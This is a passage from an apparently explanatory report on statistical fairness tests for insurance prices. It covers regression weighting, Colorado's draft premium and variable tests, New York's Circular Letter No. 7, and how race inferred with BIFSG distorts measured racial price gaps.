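Whether the spread should count depends on the complaint. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* defends comparing averages when the concern is a systematic difference between groups, as with salary recommendations, because forcing whole distributions to match can reduce accuracy even when the averages are already equal. That argument is reasonable if a regulator wants to know whether a group pays too much in total, but it is weaker if the complaint is about the group a customers who pay $800.

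### How the regression weights customers

When gaps differ between classes, the coefficient is a weighted average of them. If each class has its own control, the regression compares people only within classes, and class x counts in proportion to

n_x · s_x · (1 − s_x),

where n_x is the number of customers in the class and s_x is group a's share of them. *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) traces this formula to a 1998 paper by the economist Joshua Angrist. For classes of the same size, the weight is largest when the two groups are equally common. It is zero when everyone belongs to one group, because there is nobody to compare. Evenly mixed classes count more because they allow more precise comparisons.

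These weights can differ a lot from the number of people affected. Suppose two classes have 1,000 customers each.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group a's share | 10% | 50% |
| Price gap | $80 | $0 |
| Weight in the regression | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 90 | 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250 |
| Members of group a | 100 | 500 |
| Members of group b | 900 | 500 |

The coefficient is $80 × 90 ÷ 340, or about $21. But only 100 of the 600 members of group a pay the extra $80, so the average extra charge across the group is about $13, which is the adjusted gap as defined in the earlier algebra. Averaging over group b's members instead gives $51, and over all customers $40.

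The difference matters if a regulator uses the coefficient to work out compensation. Group a's members paid $8,000 too much in total, but multiplying the unrounded coefficient by the 600 members would give about $12,700.

Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, found that under certain conditions the coefficient is a weighted average of the average gap for one group's members and the average gap for the other's, and that the smaller group's average tends to get more weight. In the example, group a makes up 30 percent of customers, but its $13 average gets 79 percent of the weight and group b's $51 average gets 21 percent.

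Because of this tendency, the coefficient will often be close to the right answer when group a is a small minority and the question is how much its members overpay. If group a makes up most of an insurer's customers, the coefficient instead tends toward the average for group b's members, which is what group a would overpay if it had group b's mix of risks.

Real gaps can vary enough for the choice of weights to change the average. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) compares pay in remote and on-site jobs using 35,618 LinkedIn postings, divided into ten cells by industry, experience level and type of work. Remote jobs paid about 52 percent more in the cell where they were rarest and 5 percent more where they were most common. The average gap was about 15 percent when the cells were weighted by their number of remote jobs and 24 percent when they were weighted by on-site jobs. The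 regression gave 16 percent, close to the average weighted by remote jobs, even though those were only 13 percent of the postings.

Słoczyński's own example is more extreme, and uses data on a US job training programme in which participants made up 1.1 percent of the sample. A regression estimated that the programme raised yearly earnings by $794. When he let the effect vary with people's characteristics, the estimate for participants was almost the same, a gain of $796, but the estimate for everyone else was a loss of $4,996. The average over the whole sample was a loss of $4,930, so the regression coefficient had the wrong sign for the sample as a whole.

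The unit of data also affects the weighting. In Huang and Hooker's regressions, each row is one zip code, so a zip code with 500 drivers has the same influence as one with 50,000 if the two are otherwise alike. Their coefficients therefore describe the gap between zip codes, which can differ from the gap averaged over drivers.

### Estimating a separate gap for each class

An analyst can avoid the hidden weights by estimating the gap in each class and then choosing how to average the results. The same regression can do this with interactions, which are extra terms that let the gap change with X:

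P = μ + β·1(A = a) + γ′X + δ′X·1(A = a) + ε.

The gap at x is now β + δ′x. In the example with gaps of +$60 and −$60, let X equal 1 for high-risk customers and 0 for low-risk ones. Then β is $60 and δ is −$120, so the regression recovers both gaps. Averaging the estimated gap over the members of group a gives the average amount they overpay, without using the regression's own weights. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) also suggests a regression with every interaction when the groups' shares vary between classes.

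Estimating the gap separately in each class bases each estimate on fewer people. In a class with 1,000 customers and ten members of group a, a single unusual premium can shift the estimated gap considerably. Testing many classes also produces false alarms. If no class had a gap, testing 100 of them with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would still flag about five. Interactions reduce both problems if they follow a simple pattern, such as a gap that grows steadily with mileage, but the analyst then has to assume that the pattern is right.

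A workable compromise is to choose a few broad risk classes before looking at the prices and report the gap in each class beside the overall coefficient. Huang and Hooker include a similar step in their audit procedure, re-running the test within risk tiers and geographic areas, but only after an insurer fails the overall test. An insurer whose gaps cancel out across tiers or areas could therefore pass without further checks.

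### Parity at chosen quantiles or in the tails

The gap for each class is still a difference between average prices, so it cannot detect a difference in spread. Two proposals from 2026 check selected parts of the price distribution without requiring all of it to match across groups.

Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, require groups to match only at chosen points. A regulator might require half of each group to pay $600 or less and 90 percent of each group to pay $1,000 or less. In symbols, for each chosen price z and share ℓ,

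Pr(P ≤ z | A = a) = Pr(P ≤ z | A = b) = ℓ.

Prices between those points can differ. The researchers compare this to pay-transparency rules that require employers to report medians and quartiles. Adding more points brings the requirement closer to full demographic parity. Even one well-placed point would show the earlier difference in spread, since half of group a pays more than $700 and nobody in group b does. But the regulator has to choose the points well, because the two groups would look identical at $300 or $900.

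*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) focuses on the highest values. Its criterion sets a threshold and the share of each group that may fall above it, and requires the groups' distributions to match above that threshold. With a threshold of $1,000 and a share of 10 percent, for example, one-tenth of each group would pay more than $1,000. If one-tenth of those people in one group paid more than $1,500, the same would have to be true in every other group. The distributions could differ below $1,000. This could suit a regulator who worries mainly about premiums high enough to make people drop their cover.

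The researchers also show how to meet the criterion while changing prices as little as possible. In the simplest case, people at the same rank within their groups, above the threshold, pay a weighted average of the groups' original prices at that rank. If the 95th-percentile premium is $1,100 in group a and $1,300 in group b, and the groups are the same size, both become $1,200. Both proposals use group membership to set the adjusted price, so they face the legal objection to charging men and women differently.

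As published, both criteria are unconditional, so they make no allowance for differences in risk between the groups. A conditional version would compare the groups separately at each combination of legitimate factors:

Pr(P ≤ z | X = x, A = a) = Pr(P ≤ z | X = x, A = b).

The chosen prices would probably have to vary with x, because a $1,000 premium may be extreme for a low-risk driver but ordinary for a high-risk one. The samples would also be small. In a class of 1,000 customers with 10 percent in group a, only ten members of group a are in the most expensive tenth of their group.

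Quantile regression, which models a percentile instead of the average, can pool the classes as ordinary regression does. For example, an analyst could estimate the gap in the 90th-percentile premium at equal values of X. Unless the equation includes interactions, this also assumes that the gap is the same at every X.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) show how to condition without such an assumption in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. In their example, a model predicts students' grades, and they want boys and girls of equal ability to have the same distribution of predicted grades. They divide ability into intervals and match the two distributions within each one. As with Kim and colleagues' bins, the intervals must be neither too wide nor too narrow.

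They proved that, with well-chosen intervals, the upper limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of people, so halving the limit takes about eight times as much data. Their proof also assumes that the distribution of predictions changes smoothly with ability and that ability has the same distribution in both groups. Insurance is harder because there are usually several legitimate factors, and an adjustment is needed because the groups differ in them.

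## The tests proposed in Colorado and New York

Colorado has come closest to legally requiring insurers to measure an adjusted gap. Its insurance regulator drafted a regression test for life insurance in September 2023. New York issued guidance in 2024 that lets insurers decide more for themselves, including which factors count as legitimate.

### Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) bars insurers from unfairly discriminating by race or color, ethnicity, national origin, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity and expression. The act mainly targets external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits or home ownership, that insurers use alongside traditional underwriting factors. It also covers algorithms that use such data.

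Under the act, using external data is unfair if the data correlate with a protected attribute and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that attribute that "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. Suppose an external score adds 10 percent to one racial group's average premium. If the group's higher losses and costs account for the full 10 percent, the insurer has a good defence. If they account for only a 7 percent increase, the other 3 points are excess. The act doesn't say how large an excess is still reasonable.

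An insurer can justify a large raw gap by pointing to losses, so this test is not demographic parity. It is closer to comparing people with the same estimated risk than to comparing people who match on a fixed list of factors.

An earlier version of the bill targeted proxies instead. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021), it would have treated a data source as unfair if its predictive power came "in substantial part" from its correlation with a protected class. For example, using a customer's native language would have been unfair if it predicted claims only because it revealed race. The enacted definition could allow its use, as long as the resulting price difference was no larger than the difference in losses.

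The act left the choice of test to the state's insurance commissioner, who must write separate rules for each type of insurance after consulting insurers and consumer representatives. Insurers do not have to ask customers about their race or any other protected attribute. The rules must give insurers reasonable time to fix a problem, and the documents they submit stay confidential. The commissioner may publish combined or anonymised data, so the public might learn how large the gaps are across the market but not which insurers have them.

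### The draft premium test

The Colorado Division of Insurance began with life insurance. Its draft *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* applies to life insurers that use external data, or models built on it, to accept and price customers. It contains an approval test and a premium test, and a bad result in either leads to a further test of individual variables.

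The insurer first estimates each customer's race or ethnicity with BIFSG, a method that uses first name, surname and address. The categories are Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white. For the premium test, the insurer then fits a regression like the one in the previous section:

P = μ + β₁·Hispanic + β₂·Black + β₃·Asian + γ′X + ε.

Here P is the premium rate per $1,000 of face amount, which is the sum the policy pays on death. White customers are the comparison group, so β₂ is how much more Black customers pay per $1,000 than white customers with the same X. The insurer may include five control variables in X: policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use.

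The insurer next checks whether each adjusted gap is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real difference. If the gap is not significant, testing ends. Otherwise, the insurer compares it with a tolerance of 5 percent of the average premium rate for all policies. If the gap reaches that tolerance, the insurer moves on to the variable test.

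The approval test follows the same steps but uses logistic regression because the outcome is yes or no. Its threshold is a five-percentage-point difference in approval rates.

Suppose the average premium rate is $2.00, so a $500,000 policy costs $1,000 a year and the tolerance is $0.10. The table shows three insurers that charge Black customers more than comparable white customers. At each, prices vary around the regression's predictions with a standard deviation of $1.20. Each insurer has far more white customers than Black customers, so the standard error of the gap depends almost entirely on the number of Black customers.

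| Adjusted gap | Black customers | Standard error | Significant? | Share of average rate | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.12 | 1,600 | $0.03 | Yes | 6% | Variable test |
| $0.08 | 3,600 | $0.02 | Yes | 4% | None |
| $0.30 | 36 | $0.20 | No | 15% | None |

The insurer with the largest gap faces no further testing. Its gap comes to $150 a year on a $500,000 policy, but the insurer never compares it with the tolerance because it is not statistically significant. With only 36 Black customers, any gap below about $0.39, almost four times the tolerance, would end the test in the same way. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a $0.09 discount to a $0.69 surcharge. There are too few data to show whether the insurer's prices are fair, yet the practical result is the same as for the insurer with the $0.08 gap.

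The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association, raised this problem in its comments on the draft. It urged the regulator to consider how the test should change when there is too little data, which is most likely at small companies. It also warned, as Huang and Hooker do, that very large samples tend to make any gap statistically significant. The tolerance mostly resolves the second concern, since the $0.08 gap is highly significant but has no consequence under the test. The tolerance does not address small samples. The third insurer would not pass an equivalence test, which requires an insurer to show that its gap is within the tolerance.

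### What the controls include and leave out

Colorado's draft does not name the fairness criterion behind its tests. Huang and Hooker interpret the premium test as the mean-based version of conditional demographic parity, and its 5 percent clause as a relaxed version that allows a limited gap. They say this interpretation is their own. It is a natural one, although their audit of Illinois car insurers also attributes to Colorado a minimum price ratio of 0.80 that is not in the draft.

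The match holds only if the insurer uses the controls, which the draft makes optional. With no controls, the regression compares the groups' raw averages, so the insurer is testing the mean version of demographic parity. Insurers can choose from 32 combinations of the five factors, and they have to report which factors they used but not the results they would have gotten with the other combinations.

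The choice of controls can decide the result. Suppose Black customers pay $0.12 more than white customers of the same age but are younger on average, which lowers their average rate by $0.10. An insurer that controls for age finds a gap of $0.12 and has to run the variable test. If it leaves age out, it finds a gap of $0.02 and doesn't have to run the test. A final rule could prevent this by requiring the controls.

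The most surprising omission is medical history, which is central to life insurance pricing. Suppose diabetes adds $2.00 to the premium rate, and 15 percent of group a and 10 percent of group b have it. Diabetes alone then creates a gap of $0.10, enough to reach the tolerance even if external data have no effect on anyone's price. The American Academy of Actuaries suggested health history as an appropriate control and asked how the regulator had chosen the list.

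There is a case for a short list of controls, because differences in health can reflect unequal access to medical care, and controlling for them would hide the resulting price gap. A gap that reaches the tolerance also leads only to more testing, and the variable test includes medical history. But under the act, higher losses can justify a price gap, so the premium test can flag gaps that the act allows.

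The test can also miss gaps that the act forbids. Its regression contains no data on deaths or claims, so it cannot show whether a surcharge matches the risk. Controlling for tobacco use would hide an excessive surcharge on smokers, as in the earlier health insurance example.

The draft controls for policy type only crudely, by dividing policies into permanent and term insurance and then dividing term policies by length. The American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that the permanent category combines whole life policies, which are guaranteed, with universal life policies, which are not. It also combines policies that involve full medical underwriting with simplified ones, such as small policies meant to cover final expenses. These products have different expected death rates and different prices per $1,000. If one group buys more of the expensive kinds, the regression will show a racial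 gap even when everyone who buys the same product pays the same price.

The draft's test controls for gender, even though the act protects people from unfair discrimination by sex. This makes sense in a test for racial gaps because women live longer on average, so a racial group with more female customers would look undercharged without the control. But the draft has no separate test for sex, religion, disability or the other protected attributes. A life insurer could overcharge women relative to their risk without affecting its result, as long as it did so equally in every racial group.

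### Two readings of the 5 percent clause

When a gap is significant, the insurer must determine whether the premium rate is "at least 5% more than the average premium rate" for all policies. The draft does not specify whose premium rate to compare, or whether to adjust it first.

One reading is that the adjusted gap should be compared with 5 percent of the average rate, as in the three cases above. Huang and Hooker read the clause this way, and it fits the approval test, where the threshold explicitly applies to the regression's estimate. The other reading is that the test is whether the group's actual average rate is 5 percent above the average for everyone. The reporting rules give this reading some support because they call for each group's average premium rate, not the adjusted gap.

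The two readings can lead to opposite results:

| | Average rate for the group | Adjusted gap | Adjusted gap as a share of $2.00 | Group's average compared with $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger group | $2.02 | $0.12 | 6% | 1% higher |
| Older group | $2.20 | $0.04 | 2% | 10% higher |

If both gaps are significant, only the younger group's gap leads to the variable test under the first reading, and only the older group's does under the second. The second reading also makes the controls largely pointless, since the insurer would adjust for age when checking whether a gap is significant but not when checking its size.

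Another drawback of comparing a group with the overall average is that the average includes the group itself. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are Hispanic and pay $2.08, while the rest are white and pay $1.92. The gap is 8 percent of the average rate, but Hispanic customers pay only 4 percent more than the average, so the insurer would stay below the threshold. The adjusted gap is the more sensible choice, and the final rule could specify it in a few extra words.

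### The variable test

An insurer that reaches the tolerance must look for the variables responsible. It fits two regressions of the premium rate on all its external and traditional variables, one without race and one with it. For one external variable W, such as a credit score, and one racial group a, the regressions are

P = μ₁ + φ₁W + θ₁′Z + ε₁

P = μ₂ + φ₂W + θ₂′Z + κ·1(A = a) + ε₂,

where Z contains all the other variables. If the coefficient on W changes when race enters the regression, W may have been standing in for race. Huang and Hooker therefore interpret this as a test for proxy discrimination. They note that the Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in its study of credit scores.

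Under the Colorado draft, any difference between φ₁ and φ₂, however small, makes the external variable and every model that uses it unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must immediately begin to fix the problem. For example, the variable would fail if a credit score 100 points lower added $0.100 to the premium rate in the regression without race and $0.099 in the regression with it, a difference of 50 cents a year on a $500,000 policy.

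Ordinary regression algebra shows why almost every variable would fail. The size of the shift is

φ₁ − φ₂ = κ·d,

where κ is the price gap that remains between the groups after accounting for all the variables, and d measures how strongly W is related to membership of group a once the other variables are equal. The shift is zero only if κ or d is exactly zero, which hardly ever happens in real data. The American Academy of Actuaries made the same objection in words, explaining that adding variables often changes the existing coefficients because a regression estimates them all jointly. The problem is worse in the approval test. In a logistic regression, coefficients can change even when the added variable is unrelated to the others.

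Huang and Hooker ran a comparison of this kind on their Illinois quotes, measuring how much the coefficient on an area's average claims cost changed when they added the indicator for zip codes with mostly non-white residents. The change was statistically significant at all 34 insurers, so all 34 would fail under Colorado's wording. When they also required a change of at least 10 percent, a threshold they chose themselves, they flagged 16 insurers, with changes of 10.2 to 22.2 percent.

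If the draft added a significance requirement, it would also need to specify how to calculate significance. The usual formula treats the two regressions as independent, although both describe the same prices. With that formula, none of the 34 changes was significant. When Huang and Hooker accounted for the overlap, the standard errors fell by 92 percent on average.

The variable test can also miss a real proxy because it uses premiums as the outcome. In the health insurance example, an insurer that ignores sex charges smokers $53 more than non-smokers, and much of that surcharge arises because smoking is a proxy for sex. A regression of price on smoking gives a coefficient of $53, and adding sex doesn't change it because smoking status alone determines the price (κ is zero in the formula above). In a regression of claims on smoking, adding sex reduces the coefficient from $53 to about $22.

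The Federal Trade Commission could detect proxy effects because it looked at claims. Colorado's test looks at prices, so it would detect them only by accident. If the regression reproduced an insurer's pricing formula exactly, and the formula did not use race, adding race would change no coefficients and no variable would fail. Real formulas usually multiply factors together, so a regression that adds them fits imperfectly, and some coefficients will change simply because race improves the fit. Using deaths as the outcome would solve this problem, but few of a life insurer's customers die in a given year, so small companies would have little data to analyse.

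### The life insurers' counter-draft

The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, proposed a different test to Colorado in 2024. As Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing*, describe it, the insurer again fits two regressions, with and without race, but includes the output of its own model among the variables:

outcome = μ₁ + λ₁S + γ₁′X + ε₁

outcome = μ₂ + λ₂S + γ₂′X + β·1(A = a) + ε₂.

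S is the model output, such as a risk score, and X contains the approved controls. The insurer passes if the score is statistically significant in both regressions, the confidence intervals for λ₁ and λ₂ overlap materially, and a statistical test shows no difference between them.

Adding the score as a control changes which customers the test compares. Suppose each point on the score adds $0.20 to the premium rate, and the average score is 6 in group a and 5 in group b. Members of group a then pay $0.20 more on average. If the draft's five controls explain none of this difference, the adjusted gap is 10 percent of the $2.00 average rate, twice Colorado's tolerance. But people with the same score pay the same price, so controlling for the score reduces the gap to zero. This would happen even if the score depended on shopping habits unrelated to how long people live.

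The score has this effect because it summarises everything the model uses. Controlling for it is almost the same as treating every pricing variable as a legitimate factor, which makes conditional parity trivial to satisfy. A small gap may remain because premiums also depend on things outside the model. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) raised a related problem that July, pointing out that the model's result might already include the control variables and asking what the term covered.

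The counter-draft makes more sense if the outcome is deaths or claims. The regressions then help show whether people with the same score have the same losses regardless of race. Huang and Hooker interpret the counter-draft as a test of conditional sufficiency, a criterion closely related to calibration, though the trade association did not use that term. Such a test could reveal whether a score overstates the risk of Black customers. It arguably fits the act's comparison with losses better than Colorado's own draft does, but it measures the accuracy of the score rather than the size of a price gap.

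After a public meeting on the proposal in September 2024, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with participants that "premiums are generally not a good outcome to test", because they depend on many factors outside the models. This is a reasonable objection to blaming a model for the whole price gap, but a less convincing reason to stop examining prices, since the premium is what customers pay.

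Another weakness is that none of the conditions for passing concerns β, the gap between the groups. Suppose both groups have the same distribution of scores, but members of group a pay $0.30 more at every score. Because race and the score are unrelated, adding race to the regression leaves the coefficient on the score unchanged. The insurer can pass even though the regression shows a gap of $0.30. In their own version of the test, Huang and Hooker compare the gap with a tolerance and use a change in the score's coefficient only to help diagnose a failure.

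### New York's Circular Letter No. 7

New York's Department of Financial Services proposed its guidance in January 2024 and issued the final version, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, in July. It covers underwriting and pricing in all types of insurance, whereas Colorado's draft covers only life insurance. A circular letter explains how a regulator interprets existing law and lacks the force of a new regulation. According to *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers* (Bailey, 2024), the proposal called on insurers to set up governance procedures for AI and external data and to test their models and variables for fairness.

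The letter describes an assessment in three steps. The insurer first checks whether its data or AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If it does, the insurer must find a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the effect or change the system. Even if it finds such an explanation, it must then search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet its business needs, and adopt one if it exists.

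These steps closely follow the disparate impact doctrine, except that the insurer carries out all of them itself. Colorado's draft doesn't require the search for alternatives. Suppose an insurer with a $0.12 gap can show that its external score predicts deaths. In New York it would still have to look for another score that predicts them about as well with a smaller gap. Under Colorado's draft, the outcome would depend on the variable test, whether or not a better score existed.

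The January proposal offered a choice of statistical metrics. Huang and Hooker list several of them, and the next table applies these to an invented insurer. The insurer approves 72 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants, and it has the $0.30 price gap from the earlier example.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | 72% ÷ 90% | 0.80 |
| Denials odds ratio | (28 ÷ 72) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | 3.5 |
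| Standardised mean difference in price | $0.30 ÷ $1.20 | 0.25 |
| t-test of the price gap | $0.30 ÷ $0.20 | 1.5, not significant |

The same approval decisions look tolerable or severe depending on the metric. The ratio of approval rates is 0.80, which just meets a benchmark used in US employment law, but the odds ratio is 3.5, meaning that Black applicants' odds of rejection are three and a half times as high. For prices, an insurer that chose the t-test could report no significant difference, but one that chose the standardised difference would have to report a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. New York sets no numerical threshold for any of these results. Colorado's limit is five percentage points, and the 18-point difference in approval rates is well above it.

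The proposal also asked insurers to identify "drivers of disparity", the variables that cause differences in outcomes between groups. Huang and Hooker consider this close to Colorado's variable test, because an insurer could look for these variables by checking whether their coefficients change when it adds race to a regression. New York does not prescribe that method, so its insurers can avoid the rule that any change in a coefficient counts.

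New York's proposal left open whether insurers should calculate the metrics from raw outcomes or after adjusting for legitimate factors. As Huang and Hooker point out, this lets each insurer choose between demographic parity and conditional demographic parity. Colorado's optional controls give insurers a similar choice, but limit them to five factors. In New York, an insurer could also adjust for medical history, which would be sensible, or for its own risk score, which would remove most of the gap.

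This discretion is useful because no single list of controls would suit car, home and life insurance, and a small company can choose a method that works with limited data. But insurers have an incentive to prefer metrics and controls that make their prices look fair, and a regulator cannot easily compare companies that made different choices. New York could require each insurer to choose its method before seeing the results, which would keep most of the flexibility.

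### The state of regulation in late 2026

Colorado has not adopted its test. Under the 2023 draft, life insurers would have filed their first results in April 2024, but the regulator was still discussing the method when that date passed.

Colorado's rules on how insurers manage their data and models have gone further. The Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements* has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to private car insurance and health benefit plans since 15 October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their external data and models, explain significant changes, monitor how the models perform and handle complaints about them. The board or a board committee must oversee this work, and insurers remain responsible for data and models they buy from other companies. For car insurers, external data include credit scores, location, home ownership,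 education and recordings of driving behaviour, so the rules cover many of the most disputed pricing factors.

These rules depend partly on the missing test, because insurers must have procedures to correct any unfair racial discrimination they detect through the regulator's quantitative testing requirements and must describe that testing in their annual reports. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing it in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but expected later reports to include it.

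The regulator then dropped that deadline. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the version reissued on 10 June 2026 excuses life, car and health insurers until Colorado adopts testing rules for their type of insurance. The act's ban on unfair discrimination still applies, and the commissioner can investigate any insurer's models. But five years after the act became law, an insurer that wants to prove its prices comply has no official test to run.

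Other regulators are extending their oversight of insurers' AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has widened a pilot programme for evaluating it (Law360, *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*). Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026). Insurers there would also need a way to stop AI systems from taking unauthorised actions.

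## Testing when race is not recorded

An analyst needs to know each customer's race to measure a racial price gap, but insurers seldom record it. Car and home insurers typically collect no protected attribute except gender, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Sourcing Protected Class Information in P&C Insurance* (2022). Some states forbid insurers to ask about race. Maryland law bars such questions on insurance applications, except by health insurers, and section 10141 of the California Insurance Code keeps race off applications for life and disability insurance. These laws make it harder to discriminate deliberately, but also to check whether prices differ by race.

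When race is not recorded, analysts usually infer it from names and addresses. Federal regulators did this to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Colorado's draft test requires insurers to use one such method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG).

### How BIFSG works

BIFSG starts with census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname. It then considers how common the person's first name is in each racial group, and what share of each group lives in the person's area. For race r, surname s, first name f and location g, Bayes' rule gives

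P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) P(f | r) P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) P(f | r′) P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all racial groups r′, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Andrews (2024), in *A Summary of Research Sponsored by the Society of Actuaries*, estimates the probability that a Jose Garcia in zip code 63144 is Hispanic. About 92 percent of people named Garcia are Hispanic and 5 percent are white, so the surname alone gives odds of 17 to 1 that he is Hispanic rather than white. Jose is 77 times as common a first name among Hispanic people as among white people, which raises the odds to about 1,300 to 1. The address lowers them to about 160 to 1, because a white American is about eight times as likely as a Hispanic American to live in that zip code. The estimated probability that he is Hispanic is 99.1 percent.

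Other names are less informative. The method gave Andrews a 78.5 percent chance of being white, and she remarks in her slides that it could never have classified her as Black.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if first name, surname and address are independent within each racial group. This assumption can fail because people often live near relatives who share their surname. It can also fail when racial categories are broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. When names and addresses are correlated in this way, the formula can count the same evidence twice and produce probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

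BIFSG also can't score everyone. Baeder, Baird and colleagues tested it on health insurance records from one state in *Statistical Methods for Imputing Race and Ethnicity* (2024). It produced probabilities for 75 percent of white people but only 46 percent of Black people, probably because its list of first names comes from mortgage applications. The older version, BISG, which uses only surname and address, covered 94 percent of white people and 98 percent of Black people. An insurer that used BIFSG and dropped everyone without a score could exclude more than half of its Black customers from the test.

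### How wrong labels change the gap

Analysts often turn the probabilities into labels by assigning each person to the most likely group. Suppose an insurer has 800 white customers who pay $500 and 200 Black customers who pay $600, so the true gap is $100. The method labels 40 of the Black customers white and 40 of the white customers Black.

| | Black customers | White customers | Average premium |
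|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 160 | 40 | $580 |
| Labelled white | 40 | 760 | $505 |

The measured gap is $75. Although 92 percent of the labels are correct, a quarter of the gap has disappeared, because each labelled group is a blend of both races. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (Black share of those labelled Black − Black share of those labelled white),

which here is $100 × (0.80 − 0.05). At this error rate, a true gap of 6 percent would measure 4.5 percent and fall below Colorado's 5 percent tolerance.

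This formula assumes that mislabelled customers pay the average for their true group. They may not, because both the race labels and the prices depend on addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a lender approves everyone in a richer neighbourhood and nobody in a poorer one. One race makes up 70 percent of the richer neighbourhood and 30 percent of the poorer one, and the other race makes up the rest. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but labelling everyone by the majority race of their neighbourhood produces a gap of 100 points.

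The same thing can happen with premiums. Suppose the 200 customers labelled Black all live in a mostly Black territory where everyone pays $633, and the 800 labelled white live in a mostly white territory where everyone pays $500. The measured gap is $133, but the true averages are about $607 for Black customers and $507 for white customers, so the true gap is still $100. The same 80 labelling errors that shrank the measured gap in the first example enlarge it here, because the 40 Black customers who pay the lower price count as white and the 40 white customers who pay the higher price count as Black.

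### The North Carolina study

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in car insurance prices. They used North Carolina's voter file, which records names and self-reported race, and kept the 1,851,858 licensed drivers in the 100 zip codes with the most voters. They assigned each driver the average premium listed on CarInsurance.com for that driver's zip code, age and sex. They then used BIFSG to label each driver's race and compared the labels with the self-reported data.

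| | Share of labels that were correct | Share of the group that BIFSG found |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 91% |
| Black | 74% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 79% |
| Asian | 67% | 57% |
| Other | 20% | 13% |

The paper uses the first column as its measure of accuracy, which makes the method look better at identifying Black voters than it is. BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters white, nearly a third of all Black voters in the data, and labelled 82,036 white voters Black. Xin and colleagues call these two errors comparatively balanced, but the first is 1.7 times the second.

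The next table shows how much more each group paid than white voters. The amounts are in dollars a month because the website gives monthly premiums.

| | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No controls** | | | | |
| Reported race | 2.66 | 3.55 | 2.04 | 2.53 |
| Blending alone | 1.71 | 2.52 | 1.68 | 1.33 |
| Inferred race | 3.42 | 3.32 | 1.77 | 2.93 |
| **Age and sex as controls** | | | | |
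| Reported race | 2.55 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| Inferred race | 3.26 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.77 |
| **Neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment added** | | | | |
| Reported race | 1.74 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Inferred race | 2.27 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.39 |

To isolate blending, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race, then compared the labelled groups. The average for people labelled Black was only $2.08 above the average for voters who reported being white, because more than a fifth of those labelled Black were white. The average for people labelled white was $0.37 above that figure, because some of them belonged to other groups. The resulting gap of $1.71 is about a third smaller than the gap with reported race.

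With the original premiums, the gap for Black drivers was $3.42 a month, or about $41 a year, using inferred race, compared with $32 a year using reported race. The errors tied to neighbourhood therefore widened the gap by more than the blending narrowed it. Adding controls did not correct the overstatement for Black drivers, which was 29 percent with no controls, 28 percent with controls for age and sex, and 31 percent with the neighbourhood measures as well. For the other three groups, controls brought the gaps based on inferred and reported race within six cents of each other.

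The researchers also checked where the labels were wrong. Among zip codes of the same size, there were about 122 more people labelled Black for every 100 additional Black voters. (The paper's formula gives this error the opposite sign, but the average errors it reports are consistent only with this reading.) BIFSG therefore tends to exaggerate how segregated the state is. Even after the researchers controlled for each zip code's racial makeup, income, poverty and unemployment, the remaining labelling errors were correlated with the part of premiums that race did not explain.

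A regulator can't simply take 29 percent off a gap measured elsewhere, because the study's data have important limits. The premiums are quotes for one standard driver with a clean record, good credit, a 2017 Honda Accord and the minimum liability cover. Everyone of the same age and sex in a zip code has the same premium, so after controlling for age and sex, any racial gap comes entirely from where people live. These are ideal conditions for neighbourhood errors to enlarge a gap. Among an insurer's real customers, credit scores or driving records could also create racial gaps within a neighbourhood, and blending would shrink those. The study also used census data for whole zip codes, and an insurer with street addresses could probably label people more accurately.

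### Why territory makes the problem worse

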